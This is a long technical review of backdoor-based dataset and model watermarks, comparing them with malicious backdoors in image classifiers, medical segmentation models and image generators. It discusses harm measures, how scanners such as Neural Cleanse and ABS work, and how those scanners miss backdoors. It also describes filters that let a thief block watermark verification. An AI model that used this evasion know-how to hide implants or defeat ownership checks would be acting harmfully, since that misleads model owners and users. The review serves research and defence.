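In the 2020 paper, Yiming Li and co-authors called the method harmless. Li later helped write two papers that reject this claim. In 2022, Li, Bai and colleagues argued that these watermarks create a new security risk, since anyone who knows the trigger can steer the predictions of every model trained on the data. In *Domain Watermark* (2023), Guo, Li and colleagues went further, arguing that a dataset watermark built on a backdoor can never be truly harmless, because it depends on making the model wrong about inputs it would otherwise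 get right.

### Making the wrong answers unpredictable

Li, Bai and colleagues tried to make a backdoor whose user can't choose which wrong label the model gives. In the simpler version of their untargeted watermark, the publisher puts a pattern on some training pictures and gives each a random label. The trained model then tends to misclassify pictures with the pattern, but the wrong label varies. A less noticeable version keeps the true labels and uses optimisation to find changes to the pictures that will make the trained model's answers on triggered inputs wrong and uncertain.

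To check a suspected model, the publisher compares the probability the model gives to the true label with and without the pattern. The publisher claims a match if the pattern lowers this probability by more than 0.25, and by more than chance would explain beyond that threshold. On CIFAR-10, the average drop was 0.76 for a model trained on the data with random labels and 0.002 for an independent model.

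They measured harm by how widely the answers spread. For all triggered pictures whose true class is j, let Pᵢ be the share that the model labels i. The entropy of these shares is

−Σ Pᵢ log Pᵢ

and averaging it over the classes, weighted by their size, gives the prediction dispersibility. If every triggered cat becomes a dog, the entropy for cats is 0. If triggered cats spread evenly over ten labels, it is ln 10, or about 2.30 with natural logarithms.

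The BadNets watermark had a dispersibility of 0 on CIFAR-10, while the version with random labels had 2.25. On 50 classes from ImageNet, the values were 0 and 2.72. These results support the claim that, with random labels, a person who has the trigger cannot choose which wrong label the model outputs.

These results do not show that the watermark is harmless, because the CIFAR-10 model still misclassified 92.3% of triggered pictures. On a road, a model that mistook a stop sign for an unpredictable other sign could just as easily cause an accident. Dispersibility is also not a general measure of harm. A perfect classifier that ignores the trigger would label every cat a cat and so score 0, the same as the BadNets model. Dispersibility measures how controllable the errors are, and it is useful only alongside the number of errors.

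### Using correct answers as the mark

Guo, Li and colleagues' domain watermark relies on correct answers instead of wrong ones. It makes a model correctly classify certain difficult pictures that ordinary models get wrong. Le Merrer and colleagues' mark also relied on correct answers, but with the domain watermark the publisher controls only the dataset, not the training.

The publisher first trains a transformation that changes a picture's appearance but not its true class, aiming for a style that ordinary models handle badly. Including the transformed pictures in the dataset would reveal the watermark, so the publisher instead makes small changes to 10% of the ordinary pictures and leaves all their labels correct. The publisher optimises these changes so that training on the altered pictures has a similar effect to training on the transformed ones.

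The harmful degree H is the share of verification inputs whose true label the watermarked model gets wrong. The relative harmful degree is H minus the share that a model without the watermark gets wrong, so a negative value means the watermarked model makes fewer errors. The table gives some results on CIFAR-10, where "verification success" is the share of inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the publisher looks for.

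| Dataset watermark | Clean accuracy | Verification success | H | Relative H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 91.54% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Faint blended pattern | 91.60% | 99.96% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Untargeted, random labels | 91.47% | 84.52% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Untargeted, true labels | 86.32% | 89.06% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Domain watermark | 90.86% | 90.45% | 0.10 | −0.77 |

A model without the domain watermark got 87% of the verification pictures wrong, and the watermarked model got 10% wrong. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives −0.77. The watermarked model's advantage was smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, where it got 58% of the difficult pictures right and an ordinary model got 6%. The success rate cannot rise much above the model's general accuracy, because the watermark consists of classifying pictures correctly.

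Somebody who learns this secret can only make the model give more correct answers, which is an improvement over a backdoor. But the publisher's evidence is weaker, because a rival's model might also classify the difficult pictures correctly if it generalised unusually well. A match is therefore useful evidence only while those pictures remain difficult for other models.

Neither measure of harm counts inputs outside the verification set, so both can miss a difference between a watermark and a malicious implant. The relative degree does separate the abstract pictures from the BadNets patch. If any label counts as wrong for a picture with no true class, H is 1 for both, but the relative degree is 0 for the abstract pictures because an unmarked model is also "wrong" every time. However, a list of ordinary training pictures with wrong labels, such as Li, Wang and Zhu use, would score around 0.9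 on both measures, much like the patch. The transfer test is needed to show that the patch can change the model's output on almost any picture, rather than only on those in a fixed list.

### Putting the mark in an explanation

Other designs leave the predicted label unchanged and mark something else. According to *StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), *Explanation as a Watermark* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) hides the mark in feature attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input influenced the model's output. One common attribution method, LIME, covers parts of the input in turn, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model whose weights serve as the scores. An owner can train the model so that these scores form a secret pattern on trigger inputs.

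*Watermarking Graph Neural Networks via Explanations for Ownership Protection* (2025) applies the same idea to graph neural networks. The owner selects parts of the graph and trains the network until the attribution scores of those parts align with a secret vector. In both cases, the owner's evidence no longer depends on a wrong prediction, so a harmless watermark must leave predictions the same as an unmarked model's on both trigger and ordinary inputs.

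Yu and colleagues built StealthMark for medical segmentation, in which a model classifies each pixel as part of a target, such as an organ or a tumour, or as background. The model outputs a probability for each pixel, and a threshold turns these probabilities into a mask. When a trigger is present, the StealthMark model raises the lowest background probabilities from 0 to a value such as 0.05, or lowers the highest foreground probabilities from 1 to about 0.85. Neither change crosses a threshold of 0.5, so the mask stays the same.

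During training, the owner adds a loss term that penalises the squared distance between these pixels' probabilities and the chosen value. To verify the mark, the owner runs a simple classifier on the probability maps to detect the shift, then uses LIME to display a QR code as the formal sign of ownership. The QR code makes the evidence easier to present, but the classifier gives only a yes or no for each picture.

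The main measure of harm was the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. If both regions have 100 pixels and share 90, the score is 180/200, or 90%. The table shows results on PraNet, a set of colonoscopy pictures, for SAM, a large general-purpose segmentation network, and nnUNet, a standard medical one.

| Model and trigger | Unmarked | Ordinary backdoor | StealthMark |
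|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, patch | 90.52% | 55.07% | 90.83% |
| SAM, black edge | 90.52% | 65.71% | 90.02% |
| nnUNet, patch | 71.39% | 55.51% | 71.34% |
| nnUNet, black edge | 71.39% | 29.26% | 64.32% |

StealthMark did far less damage than an ordinary backdoor in all four cases, although a fall from 71.39% to 64.32% is not negligible. Some of the difference may come from the test, because half the test pictures contained triggers, and an ordinary backdoor is supposed to produce wrong masks on those.

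Another weakness of the design as an ownership mark is that verification fails if a thief's service returns only the final mask, which doesn't show the small shifts in probability. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that medical services often provide probability maps because clinicians need to adjust the threshold.

The claim of harmlessness depends on the threshold the user sets, because the mask stays the same only while that threshold lies between the shifted background and foreground values. A clinic that lowered it below 0.05 to avoid missing faint lesions could find the whole background of a triggered picture marked as diseased, though a threshold that low would be unusual.

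### Triggers that occur by accident

A backdoor can cause harm even if nobody triggers it deliberately. Medical images often contain black borders, printed text and coloured patches left by the equipment, and these resemble common triggers. They may not need to match a trigger exactly to activate the backdoor. Yu and colleagues enlarged, rotated and moved the patch trigger in a SAM model marked with StealthMark. On PraNet, the success rate was 98.16% for the original patch, 97.80% at twice the size, 97.43% after a 30-degree rotation and 81.03% in a different corner.

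Accidental activation was measured by running the detector on PraNet test images with no added trigger and counting how often it reported one.

| Trigger reported | SAM | Swin-UNet | nnUNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black edge | 43.45% | 52.51% | 55.94% |
| Patch | 0.0073% | 15.79% | 14.93% |
| Text | 0.0012% | 27.91% | 23.81% |
| Noise | 0.00% | 35.74% | 15.20% |

The paper probably prints the two smallest non-zero figures as percentages when they are proportions, since one false alarm among the 798 test pictures would be about 0.13%. Either way, SAM rarely misidentified natural features as text or patches, but black borders set off the detector on more than 40% of clean pictures in all three models.

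With an ordinary backdoor, each such accident could produce a wrong mask for a patient. StealthMark largely avoids this harm, but the same accidents weaken the owner's evidence. For nnUNet with the black edge, the detector succeeded on 61.34% of triggered pictures and gave a false alarm on 55.94% of clean ones. If the two figures are comparable, the trigger has little effect on the detector's output.

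The risk of accidental activation depends much more on which trigger is chosen than on why it was planted. A hospital's scans routinely have black borders but are very unlikely to contain a particular abstract picture. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has the same reason as a careful owner to avoid common patterns.

### When somebody else learns the trigger

An owner's good intentions protect users only while the owner alone controls the trigger. *Have You Stolen My Model?* warns that backdoors are dangerous if malicious parties discover them. Checking a suspect model for the watermark can expose the trigger, because a thief who runs the model as a service can record the query. Li, Wang and Zhu consider an adversary who learns the secret from a single ownership proof and then blocks the triggers.

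If a watermark's secret is a list of abstract pictures and it leaks, about the worst that can happen is that a thief blocks those pictures and escapes detection, which doesn't harm the model's ordinary users. If the secret is a company's name that changes the label of nearly any picture it is added to, anyone who recorded it can attack every copy of the model, including those that honest customers bought. A leaked dataset watermark has a still wider effect, because it works on models that different people trained independently on the same data.

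Someone other than the owner who learns the trigger of a domain watermark cannot use it to cause errors. With an untargeted watermark, they can cause errors but cannot choose which ones. With an ordinary pattern watermark, they have the same control as the owner. A company that finds a working sticker trigger in its road-sign classifier therefore has a safety problem, even if the vendor can prove that the sticker is a watermark.

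## Can a scanner find a watermark, and can it say which of the two it has found?

A company that suspects a hidden behaviour in a downloaded model would want to know whether anybody planted one, which inputs activate it, and who planted it and why. A scanner examines a trained model and reports whether it seems to contain a backdoor. Some scanners also reconstruct a possible trigger. No scanner can show who trained the model or why. If an owner and an attacker trained the same logo into the same network, with the same data and the same random numbers, the two networks would have identical weights, so no scanner could tell them apart.

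Owners and attackers often choose different triggers, though, so a scanner that detects only one kind might still distinguish typical watermarks from typical backdoors. That depends on which triggers scanners detect and how often they report a trigger that nobody planted.

### Trigger inversion

One common method is trigger inversion, which uses the trained model to compute a pattern that would work as a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a scanner of this kind that many later studies have tested. The user needs the trained model and some correctly labelled pictures, but no examples of the trigger.

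The method relies on a pattern trigger sending pictures of every class to one label. Making an ordinary network label every picture "frog" usually takes a large alteration, because the alteration has to outweigh whatever the picture shows. If somebody has trained the network to label any picture with a small sticker on it "frog", an alteration the size of the sticker is enough.

Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest such alteration for each label in turn. The alteration has two parts: a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. For the pixel at position p, the altered picture x′ is

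x′ₚ = (1 − mₚ) xₚ + mₚ Δₚ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it completely. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values, so an opaque square of 4 × 4 pixels has size 16. For a label y, the method searches for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the ordinary pictures x. Here f(x′) is the network's output for the altered picture, and the loss ℓ is high when that output is far from y. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets its weight. The method adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures end up with label y. It can therefore find a working pattern for every label, even in a clean network, and the evidence of a backdoor lies in how small the mask is.

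To decide whether a mask is abnormally small, Neural Cleanse compares it with the masks for the other labels. Take an invented network with ten labels and mask sizes of 52, 48, 55, 50, 47, 53, 49, 51, 54 and 12. The median size is 50.5. The distances from the median are 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 0.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 3.5 and 38.5, and the median of these distances, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 2.5. The anomaly index of a label is

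|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable with a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The last label has an index of 38.5 / 3.71, or about 10.4. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, so it flags this one. The label with a mask of 47 has an index of only 0.9.

Medians matter because the abnormal mask barely affects them. If the rule used the mean and standard deviation instead, the mask of size 12 would lie only about 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, because the mask itself would increase the standard deviation.

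Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and a clean version of each. They had backdoored four of the networks themselves, using a white square covering about 1% of the picture as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition networks from an earlier attack, with triggers covering 7%. All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels in one backdoored face-recognition network and one label in another.

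A scan can correctly flag a network without recovering the planted trigger. In the networks with white squares, the reconstructed pattern was in the right place and looked roughly like the trigger. In the two networks from the earlier attack, it was in a different part of the picture and looked different. One of these two had a trigger made of text and a symbol, which resembled a watermark. The trigger's mask had a size of 3,598, and the reconstructed mask only 574. A user who ran the scan would have learned that something was probably wrong with one label, but would not have seen the text. If the same happened with an owner's logo, the user might detect the watermark without finding the name on it.

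### Which watermarks should it catch?

Neural Cleanse should flag the IBM group's watermark, which puts a company's name on pictures and gives those pictures a preset label. The tool searches for small patterns that send ordinary inputs to one label, and the company's name is such a pattern.

The scanner should miss the abstract pictures used by Adi and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels, and the mask would have to replace nearly all 1,024 of them to reproduce one of the memorised pictures. The search would first find a much smaller pattern that exploits ordinary weaknesses of the network. The hundred memorised pictures also have random labels, about ten per class, so even if they slightly affected the mask sizes, the effect would not single out one label.

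Wang and colleagues, who developed Neural Cleanse, define a backdoor as a hidden pattern that works on arbitrary inputs, and they treat a single mislabelled picture as ordinary data poisoning. A network with an abstract-picture watermark is therefore backdoored under the definition of Adi and colleagues but not under this one.

The same reasoning applies to an attacker's triggers, as the table shows.

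| Trigger | Owner's example | Attacker's example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pattern, one label | Company's name | Sticker that works on every class | Flagged |
| Pattern over most of the picture | Added noise | Faint blended image | Often missed |
| Isolated input | Abstract picture | One particular face | Missed |

The entry for large patterns is based on tests on German traffic signs. The scanner stopped detecting a white square when Wang and colleagues enlarged it beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the 32 × 32 picture. The limit varies with the task. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, the scanner still detected triggers covering 39% of the picture, because the masks for clean labels were also large.

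The outlier rule also depends on most labels being clean. In the traffic-sign network, it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own trigger. The search still reconstructed the triggers, but their small masks no longer stood out. An untargeted watermark, which combines a pattern with random labels, should also escape detection, because no single label receives nearly all the triggered pictures.

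Gu and colleagues trained their yellow sticker trigger only on stop signs, and a trigger trained on one class may not work on the others. This makes it harder to find, because the scanner has to search every pair of original and target classes. Wang and colleagues did this successfully for a network that recognises handwritten digits, but a network with 43 classes would need 1,806 searches instead of 43.

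A scan can also stop before it has found every trigger. When Wang and colleagues planted nine square triggers in different positions, all leading to the same label, one run of the scan found only one of them.

### Tests on watermarked networks

Published tests support this prediction only in part. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposes a watermark with a component that it describes as similar to a traditional backdoor, but Neural Cleanse did not flag any of the marked networks. All of them had an anomaly index below 2, often lower than that of the same network without the mark.

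The researchers then customised Neural Cleanse to search a much larger space of possible patterns. This version flagged 6 of 60 marked networks and 11 of 60 clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the six marked networks, it also identified the wrong labels, so it did not locate the watermark in any of them. The researchers suspect that the larger space contains many patterns that work as triggers although nobody planted them.

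This result suggests that Neural Cleanse will not catch every owner's pattern. The choice of pattern and the way the owner trains it into the model can evidently hide it from the scanner, and an attacker could use the same design.

*OVLA* (2023) tests a different design, a latent watermark that the owner checks with a secret key for the weights. Its version of Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor only if the reconstructed pattern works on more than 90% of inputs and is abnormally small. In one comparison, the patterns worked on 99.92% of inputs for a marked network and 99.91% for a clean one, so a high success rate was not evidence of a backdoor. Neither pattern was abnormally small, so the scanner would have passed both networks as clean.

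Neither result comes from a network watermarked with abstract pictures, so the prediction that Neural Cleanse misses such watermarks is based mainly on how its search works. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* takes the same view, noting that the method works only for backdoors confined to a relatively small patch of the image.

### Backdoors that scanners miss

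A scanner's failure to find a watermark means more if the scanner reliably finds ordinary backdoors. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) checked whether three well-known scanners do in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. They tested two of them, Neural Cleanse and ABS, on a white square or triangle covering 3.5% of the picture, the kind of trigger both are meant to detect.

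Neural Cleanse cannot work on a classifier with only two labels, such as a medical model that answers "disease" or "no disease". Suppose the masks for the two labels have sizes of 20 and 60. The median is 40, and both sizes are 20 away from it, so the median absolute deviation is also 20. The anomaly index is 20 / (1.4826 × 20), or 0.67. The result is the same for any two different sizes, so the index never reaches 2 and the model always passes, even if one mask is tiny.

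Neural Cleanse was also tested on four large networks with 19 to 152 layers, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. Each of the eight combinations had a clean and a backdoored version. The scanner classified both versions correctly in only one combination. It flagged both versions in two others and passed both in the remaining five. These results come from single networks rather than averages over many, but every backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered pictures. In the deeper networks, the pattern the scanner reconstructed tended to resemble the target class instead of the planted trigger.

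Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) looks for individual neurons that control a backdoor. It changes the activity of one neuron at a time to find those that strongly push the output towards a particular label. It then reconstructs a trigger for each of these neurons and reports a backdoor if any trigger works on more than 88% of inputs.

When Qiu and colleagues put the trigger on half of the training pictures, the reconstructed triggers worked well. When they put it on 11%, ABS missed the backdoor, although the planted trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. They suggest that a smaller share of poisoned pictures spreads the backdoor over many neurons. In another test, they added a backdoor to a trained network while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. For one CIFAR-10 network, ABS reconstructed a trigger with a success rate of 57.7% in the clean version and 56.0%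 in the backdoored one.

ABS also found no watermark in ten networks marked with the piracy-resistant scheme. This is weak evidence that the scheme hides its mark particularly well, because ABS missed some ordinary backdoors too and may miss many backdoors of any kind.

### Training a detector on marked networks

Another neural network can detect a watermark without reconstructing its trigger, if it is trained to recognise the traces that watermarks leave in the weights. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad and colleagues built such a detector for classifiers of handwritten digits.

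They trained many classifiers, some with a watermark and some without. In one experiment the watermark was the word "TEST", printed in a fixed position on some of the training pictures, and the marked pictures all received the same label. In another it was a fixed noise pattern. For each classifier, they recorded the first layer's weights and biases (a bias is a constant added to a neuron's input) and each layer's average activity on ordinary pictures. They then trained a small two-layer network to tell from these numbers whether a classifier had a watermark.

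For the printed word, they trained the detector for 50 seconds on 294 marked and unmarked classifiers, and it then labelled all 33 held-out classifiers correctly. For the noise pattern, they trained on 113 classifiers and again reported perfect results.

Using the detector requires white-box access, knowledge of how the owner embeds the watermark, correct labels for the task, and enough data and computing power to train many accurate classifiers. Training them takes little computing time for digits, since Shafieinejad and colleagues trained a marked classifier in about three minutes. For a large commercial model it would usually be impractical, and somebody who could do it would have little reason to use another company's model.

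A perfect score on 33 classifiers is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%, at 95% confidence. The watermarks were probably easy to detect, because the marked pictures made up about 10% of the training data and all had the same label. That label therefore had roughly twice as many training examples as any other. The average weights and biases in the first layer differed visibly between marked and unmarked classifiers.

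Adi and colleagues used only a hundred abstract pictures and spread them over all the labels, which may leave a much fainter trace. Shafieinejad and colleagues expected their method to work on other backdoor-based watermarks, but they reported detection results only for the word and noise watermarks. They tested no malicious backdoors, so their experiment shows only that a detector can tell certain watermarked classifiers from unmarked ones. An attacker could train in the word "TEST" by the same procedure, so an alarm would not show that an owner had put it there.

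There is also reason to doubt that such a detector would work on networks someone else trained. The third scanner that Qiu and colleagues examined, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), uses the same idea on a larger scale. Its user trains thousands of clean and backdoored networks, sends each a few specially chosen inputs, and trains a classifier on their outputs. The classifier then scores each new network, and a high score indicates a backdoor.

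To judge a single network, the user needs a threshold above which a score counts as high. Qiu and colleagues used the median score of the training networks. When they applied this threshold to new networks, accuracy was close to 50% in every test, no better than guessing, because the new networks' scores fell in a different range.

They also changed how long the test networks trained. They measured the results by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. For one type of CIFAR-10 network, the AUC was 43.2% when clean and backdoored networks trained for the same time. When the clean networks trained for twice as long, it fell to 13.3%, which means MNTD usually rated the clean network as more suspicious. The score seems to have depended more on training time than on the backdoor.

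Shafieinejad and colleagues trained and tested their detector on networks they had made themselves by one procedure. Their perfect result may not hold for a vendor's network, which will usually differ from the user's own examples in training time, data and design.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Even a reliable search for triggers will find some in networks that nobody has tampered with, the "ghost" backdoors mentioned earlier. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) searched 54 models, 40 for images and 14 for language, which they had downloaded from sources they considered trustworthy. They found 315 of these backdoors, with at least one in every model.

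One of the image models was a standard ImageNet classifier from the official website of PyTorch, a programming library. A patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made it give the same wrong label to 93.82% of 50,000 test pictures. The patch for a deliberately backdoored ImageNet model, which the group used for comparison, had about five times the area.

The total of 315 depends on Tao and colleagues' broad definition, which counts any alteration that works often enough and is no larger than a planted trigger of the same type. One type replaces half of the picture with part of a picture from another class. On CIFAR-10 this worked 99.95% of the time on average, which the group does not find surprising. Small patches are better evidence of a hidden weakness, and they worked on 88.31% of pictures on average across 20 ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers.

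Tao and colleagues also ran existing scanners on the downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24 of the inherent backdoors, ABS found 53, and a scanner called Pixel found 65, all of them patches. Whether these are false alarms depends on what the user wants to know. An attacker could exploit them, so the findings are useful to a user who cares only about safety. But a user who took them as evidence that the supplier had planted something would be wrong, because none of them were planted.

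The main cause appears to be the training data. Tao and colleagues trained three networks on different random 80% samples of the same pictures. They computed a trigger for each network and tried it on the other two, where it worked between 80.9% and 96.3% of the time. They suspect that all three networks had learned the same superficial features from the data.

One way to check an alarm is therefore to test the reconstructed pattern on a network that somebody else trained independently. If it works there too, it is probably inherent, because a privately planted trigger should not affect a network it wasn't planted in. A failure to transfer is less informative, since inherent triggers do not always carry over between different designs. Those found in ResNet-50, a conventional image classifier, rarely worked on a vision transformer, which has a different internal structure. A pattern that does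 transfer could also be a dataset watermark, which somebody planted but which works on every network trained on the marked data.

False alarms were also common in an earlier test. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2021) presents a scanner for triggers that a person can wear, such as sunglasses or a hat. For each label, the scanner first computes an abstract pattern that causes misclassification. It then finds the closest match in a collection of pictures of real accessories and pastes it on test photographs. If an accessory sends more than 80% of the photographs to one label, the scanner reports a backdoor.

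Raj and colleagues tested the scanner on ten clean and ten backdoored networks and repeated the experiment ten times. On average, it detected 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged 50% of the clean ones. They interpret the false alarms as accidental backdoors, which fits the findings of Tao and colleagues. The experiment was small and covered only one kind of trigger, so these error rates can't be assumed to hold for image scanners in general.

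Suppose that 10 of 1,000 face-recognition networks contain a malicious implant, 50 contain an owner's pattern watermark, and 940 contain neither. If the scanner detects 94% of both kinds of backdoor and flags half of the other networks, it will flag about 9 networks with implants, 47 with watermarks and 470 with neither. Fewer than 2% of the flagged networks will contain an implant. A user who rejected every flagged network would avoid most of the implants but would also discard half of the sound networks and nearly all the watermarked ones.

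The reconstructed trigger does not necessarily help to tell whether these alarms come from watermarks or backdoors. In a separate test on 50 backdoored networks, Raj and colleagues found an accessory that worked on more than 80% of photographs in 92% of cases. The scanner's top five suggestions included the attacker's accessory, judged by type and colour, in only 74% of cases. The scanner sometimes finds a different object that works just as well, so the object it returns is poor evidence of what somebody planted and even weaker evidence of why they planted it.

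### Has anyone tried to sort the two?

A limited literature search found no experiment that tested whether a detector could tell watermarked image models from maliciously backdoored ones, though one may exist. *BlockDoor* (2024) reports a lack of studies even on the simpler problem of determining conclusively whether a network has a watermark.

*OVLA* compares clean networks, OVLA-marked networks and a network with a BadNets backdoor, which it treats as an example of a watermark. Gu and colleagues had introduced the same technique as an attack. In an experiment that sorted watermarks from backdoors, the correct label for the BadNets network would depend on which paper it was taken from.

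A badly designed experiment could easily make a detector look better at telling watermarks from implants than it is. If all the watermarks were sets of abstract pictures and all the implants were stickers, a detector that recognised stickers would sort them almost perfectly. It would still fail on exceptions such as the IBM group's watermark, which used a company name, and the attack that used a single face.

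A fairer experiment would include pattern triggers and isolated triggers in both groups, with the same range of labels and the same share of the training data. A detector could then tell the groups apart only if owners and attackers differed in some other habit, such as where they put the pattern or how long they train it in. Such differences might make one explanation more likely in a particular case, but they would be weak evidence against a careful attacker, who could copy an owner's published method exactly.

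## What happens when a defender filters or cleans a model without knowing which it holds?

A company that doesn't know whether its model contains a watermark or a backdoor can still screen inputs to keep triggers from reaching the model, or alter the weights to try to erase anything planted in them. Researchers developed several such defences against backdoors, but a thief can also use them against watermarks. If one of them reliably removed backdoors and spared watermarks, running it would distinguish the two without a scanner.

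### A filter built against implants

*Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a filter that Gao and colleagues designed to catch malicious triggers. The filter blends each incoming picture with various image patterns and runs the blends through the model. The model's label for an ordinary picture varies from blend to blend because the patterns partly cover the picture's content. If the picture contains a trigger the model responds to, the label tends to stay the same, so the labels have low entropy.

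A company's name used as a watermark should set off this filter just as an attacker's sticker does, because both work on nearly any picture. An abstract picture used as a watermark should pass, because the network memorised that one picture and blending changes it. An attacker's isolated trigger, such as one particular face, should pass too. These are predictions from how the filter works, and the network might still recognise a memorised picture after blending.

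### How well can a thief recognise triggers?

Li, Wang and Zhu studied a thief who runs a stolen model as an online service and puts a filter in front of it. If the filter flags an input as a trigger, the service returns a false label. Otherwise it returns the model's real answer. The filter leaves the watermark in the model's weights, but the owner can no longer prove it's there by querying the service.

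The filter depends on what the thief knows. If the owner revealed the secret in an earlier dispute, the thief can keep a list of the triggers. If all triggers share an obvious trait, such as pixel values outside the normal range, a simple rule is enough. In other cases the thief trains a classifier on examples of triggers and an equal number of ordinary queries. Li, Wang and Zhu assume that the watermarking method is public and only the owner's key is secret, so the thief can use the method to produce example triggers.

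They score a watermark by how badly the best such classifier does:

score = 2 × (1 − highest AUC)

The AUC means the same as in the MNTD tests, except that the classifier is separating triggers from ordinary inputs instead of backdoored networks from clean ones. The score is 0 if the classifier always ranks triggers as more suspicious than ordinary inputs (an AUC of 1), and 1 if it guesses (an AUC of 0.5).

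Nobody can try every possible classifier, so Li, Wang and Zhu trained four simple ones, the most complex being a two-layer neural network. A better classifier could only lower the scores, so the published values are upper limits. The table lists these values for classifiers trained on 500 triggers and 500 ordinary inputs, and the AUC each implies.

| Trigger | Score | Implied AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.00 | 1.00 |
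| Stamp on the picture | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Slight hidden change | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Out-of-range pixel values | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary training pictures | 0.99 | 0.505 |

The last row is the paper's own design, which uses mislabelled training pictures as triggers. A classifier can't tell these triggers from ordinary pictures by their appearance, because both come from the same source. A thief who also had the training data might still catch them by flagging any query that exactly matches a training picture, since ordinary customers would seldom send one.

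The labels could also reveal such triggers. A thief who had learned the owner's key could compute the label that the scheme assigns to a picture and become suspicious if the model returned that label. The owner therefore submits the pictures in random order and reveals the right order only after the service has answered. Each label depends on the pictures that precede it in the right order, so the thief cannot compute it before answering.

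A filter with an AUC close to 1 can still flag many ordinary queries by mistake. Suppose an owner sends 100 triggers among a million ordinary queries, and the filter flags 95% of the triggers and 5% of the ordinary queries. The thief would block 95 triggers but also give false labels to about 50,000 ordinary queries. In the experiments, though, filters trained on enough examples had little effect on accuracy for ordinary queries.

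Li, Wang and Zhu compared triggers with ordinary inputs but not with malicious triggers, so the score measures how unusual a trigger looks, not its purpose. A stamp would presumably be just as easy to recognise if an attacker had chosen it. The material available for training the filter does differ, because owners who use a published method supply examples of their kind of trigger and attackers usually don't. A filter trained on known watermarks might therefore block many of them but miss a malicious implant with an unfamiliar trigger, which is what a user worried about safety most needs it to block.

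### Different filters for different triggers

*BlockDoor* presents a wrapper with a separate filter for each of three trigger types. It assumes a thief who knows the watermarking method and has a third of the original training data, but doesn't know the triggers.

The first type of trigger is a picture with small, deliberately misleading changes. A classifier detects the changes, and a second network tries to restore the original picture before passing it on. The second type is an out-of-distribution picture. Another classifier learns to separate the model's usual pictures from those in other datasets, and the wrapper gives a random label to pictures that seem to come from other datasets. The third type is an ordinary picture with a random label. It looks like any other input, so the wrapper uses a partly trained network and a simpler classifier to infer the true label.

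The marked models all started with a trigger-set accuracy of 100%. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Trigger type | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Trigger-set accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered pictures | 84.87% | 84.75% | 12% |
| Out-of-distribution, filter trained on similar pictures | 85.94% | 79.83% | 12% |
| Out-of-distribution, similar pictures left out | 85.94% | 77.88% | 83% |
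| Random labels, first version | 85.33% | 64.45% | 2% |
| Random labels, second version | 85.33% | 71.11% | 7% |

According to the abstract, clean accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, but only the first row supports that. The filter for out-of-distribution pictures lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 8 points and worked well only when its training data resembled the triggers. A thief who doesn't know what the owner's triggers look like can't be sure of having similar pictures to train the filter on.

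Blocking triggers that are ordinary pictures with random labels lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points, presumably because the weaker classifier's mistakes reach the customer. A more accurate second classifier would reduce the loss, but a thief who had one would have little need for the stolen model. A buyer who fears an isolated malicious trigger among ordinary pictures faces the same problem, because the wrapper checks the label regardless of who assigned it.

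### An audit of image generators

The owner of a text-to-image model can use a rare word in the prompt as a trigger. *Cert-LAS* examines whether an auditor could notice such triggers in two watermarks, WatermarkDM and SleeperMark, first from the prompts and then from the pictures the model generates.

For the prompts, a small language model estimates how surprising each word is in its context and how surprising it would be without any context. The audit divides the first figure by the second and takes the highest ratio r in the prompt. The suspicion score is

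1 / (1 + e⁻ʳ)

To score the pictures, the audit generates several from the full prompt and several from the prompt without the suspected trigger. It measures how much the pictures within each group differ from one another. The score is the change in this measure relative to the group without the trigger.

WatermarkDM and SleeperMark scored similarly on prompts, at 96.42% and 95.81%, but on pictures WatermarkDM scored 93.30% and SleeperMark 2.45%. The owner of a WatermarkDM model checks for one fixed reference picture, so the triggered outputs closely resemble one another. SleeperMark hides a string of bits in pictures that remain varied, and removing the trigger hardly changes how much the pictures differ from one another.

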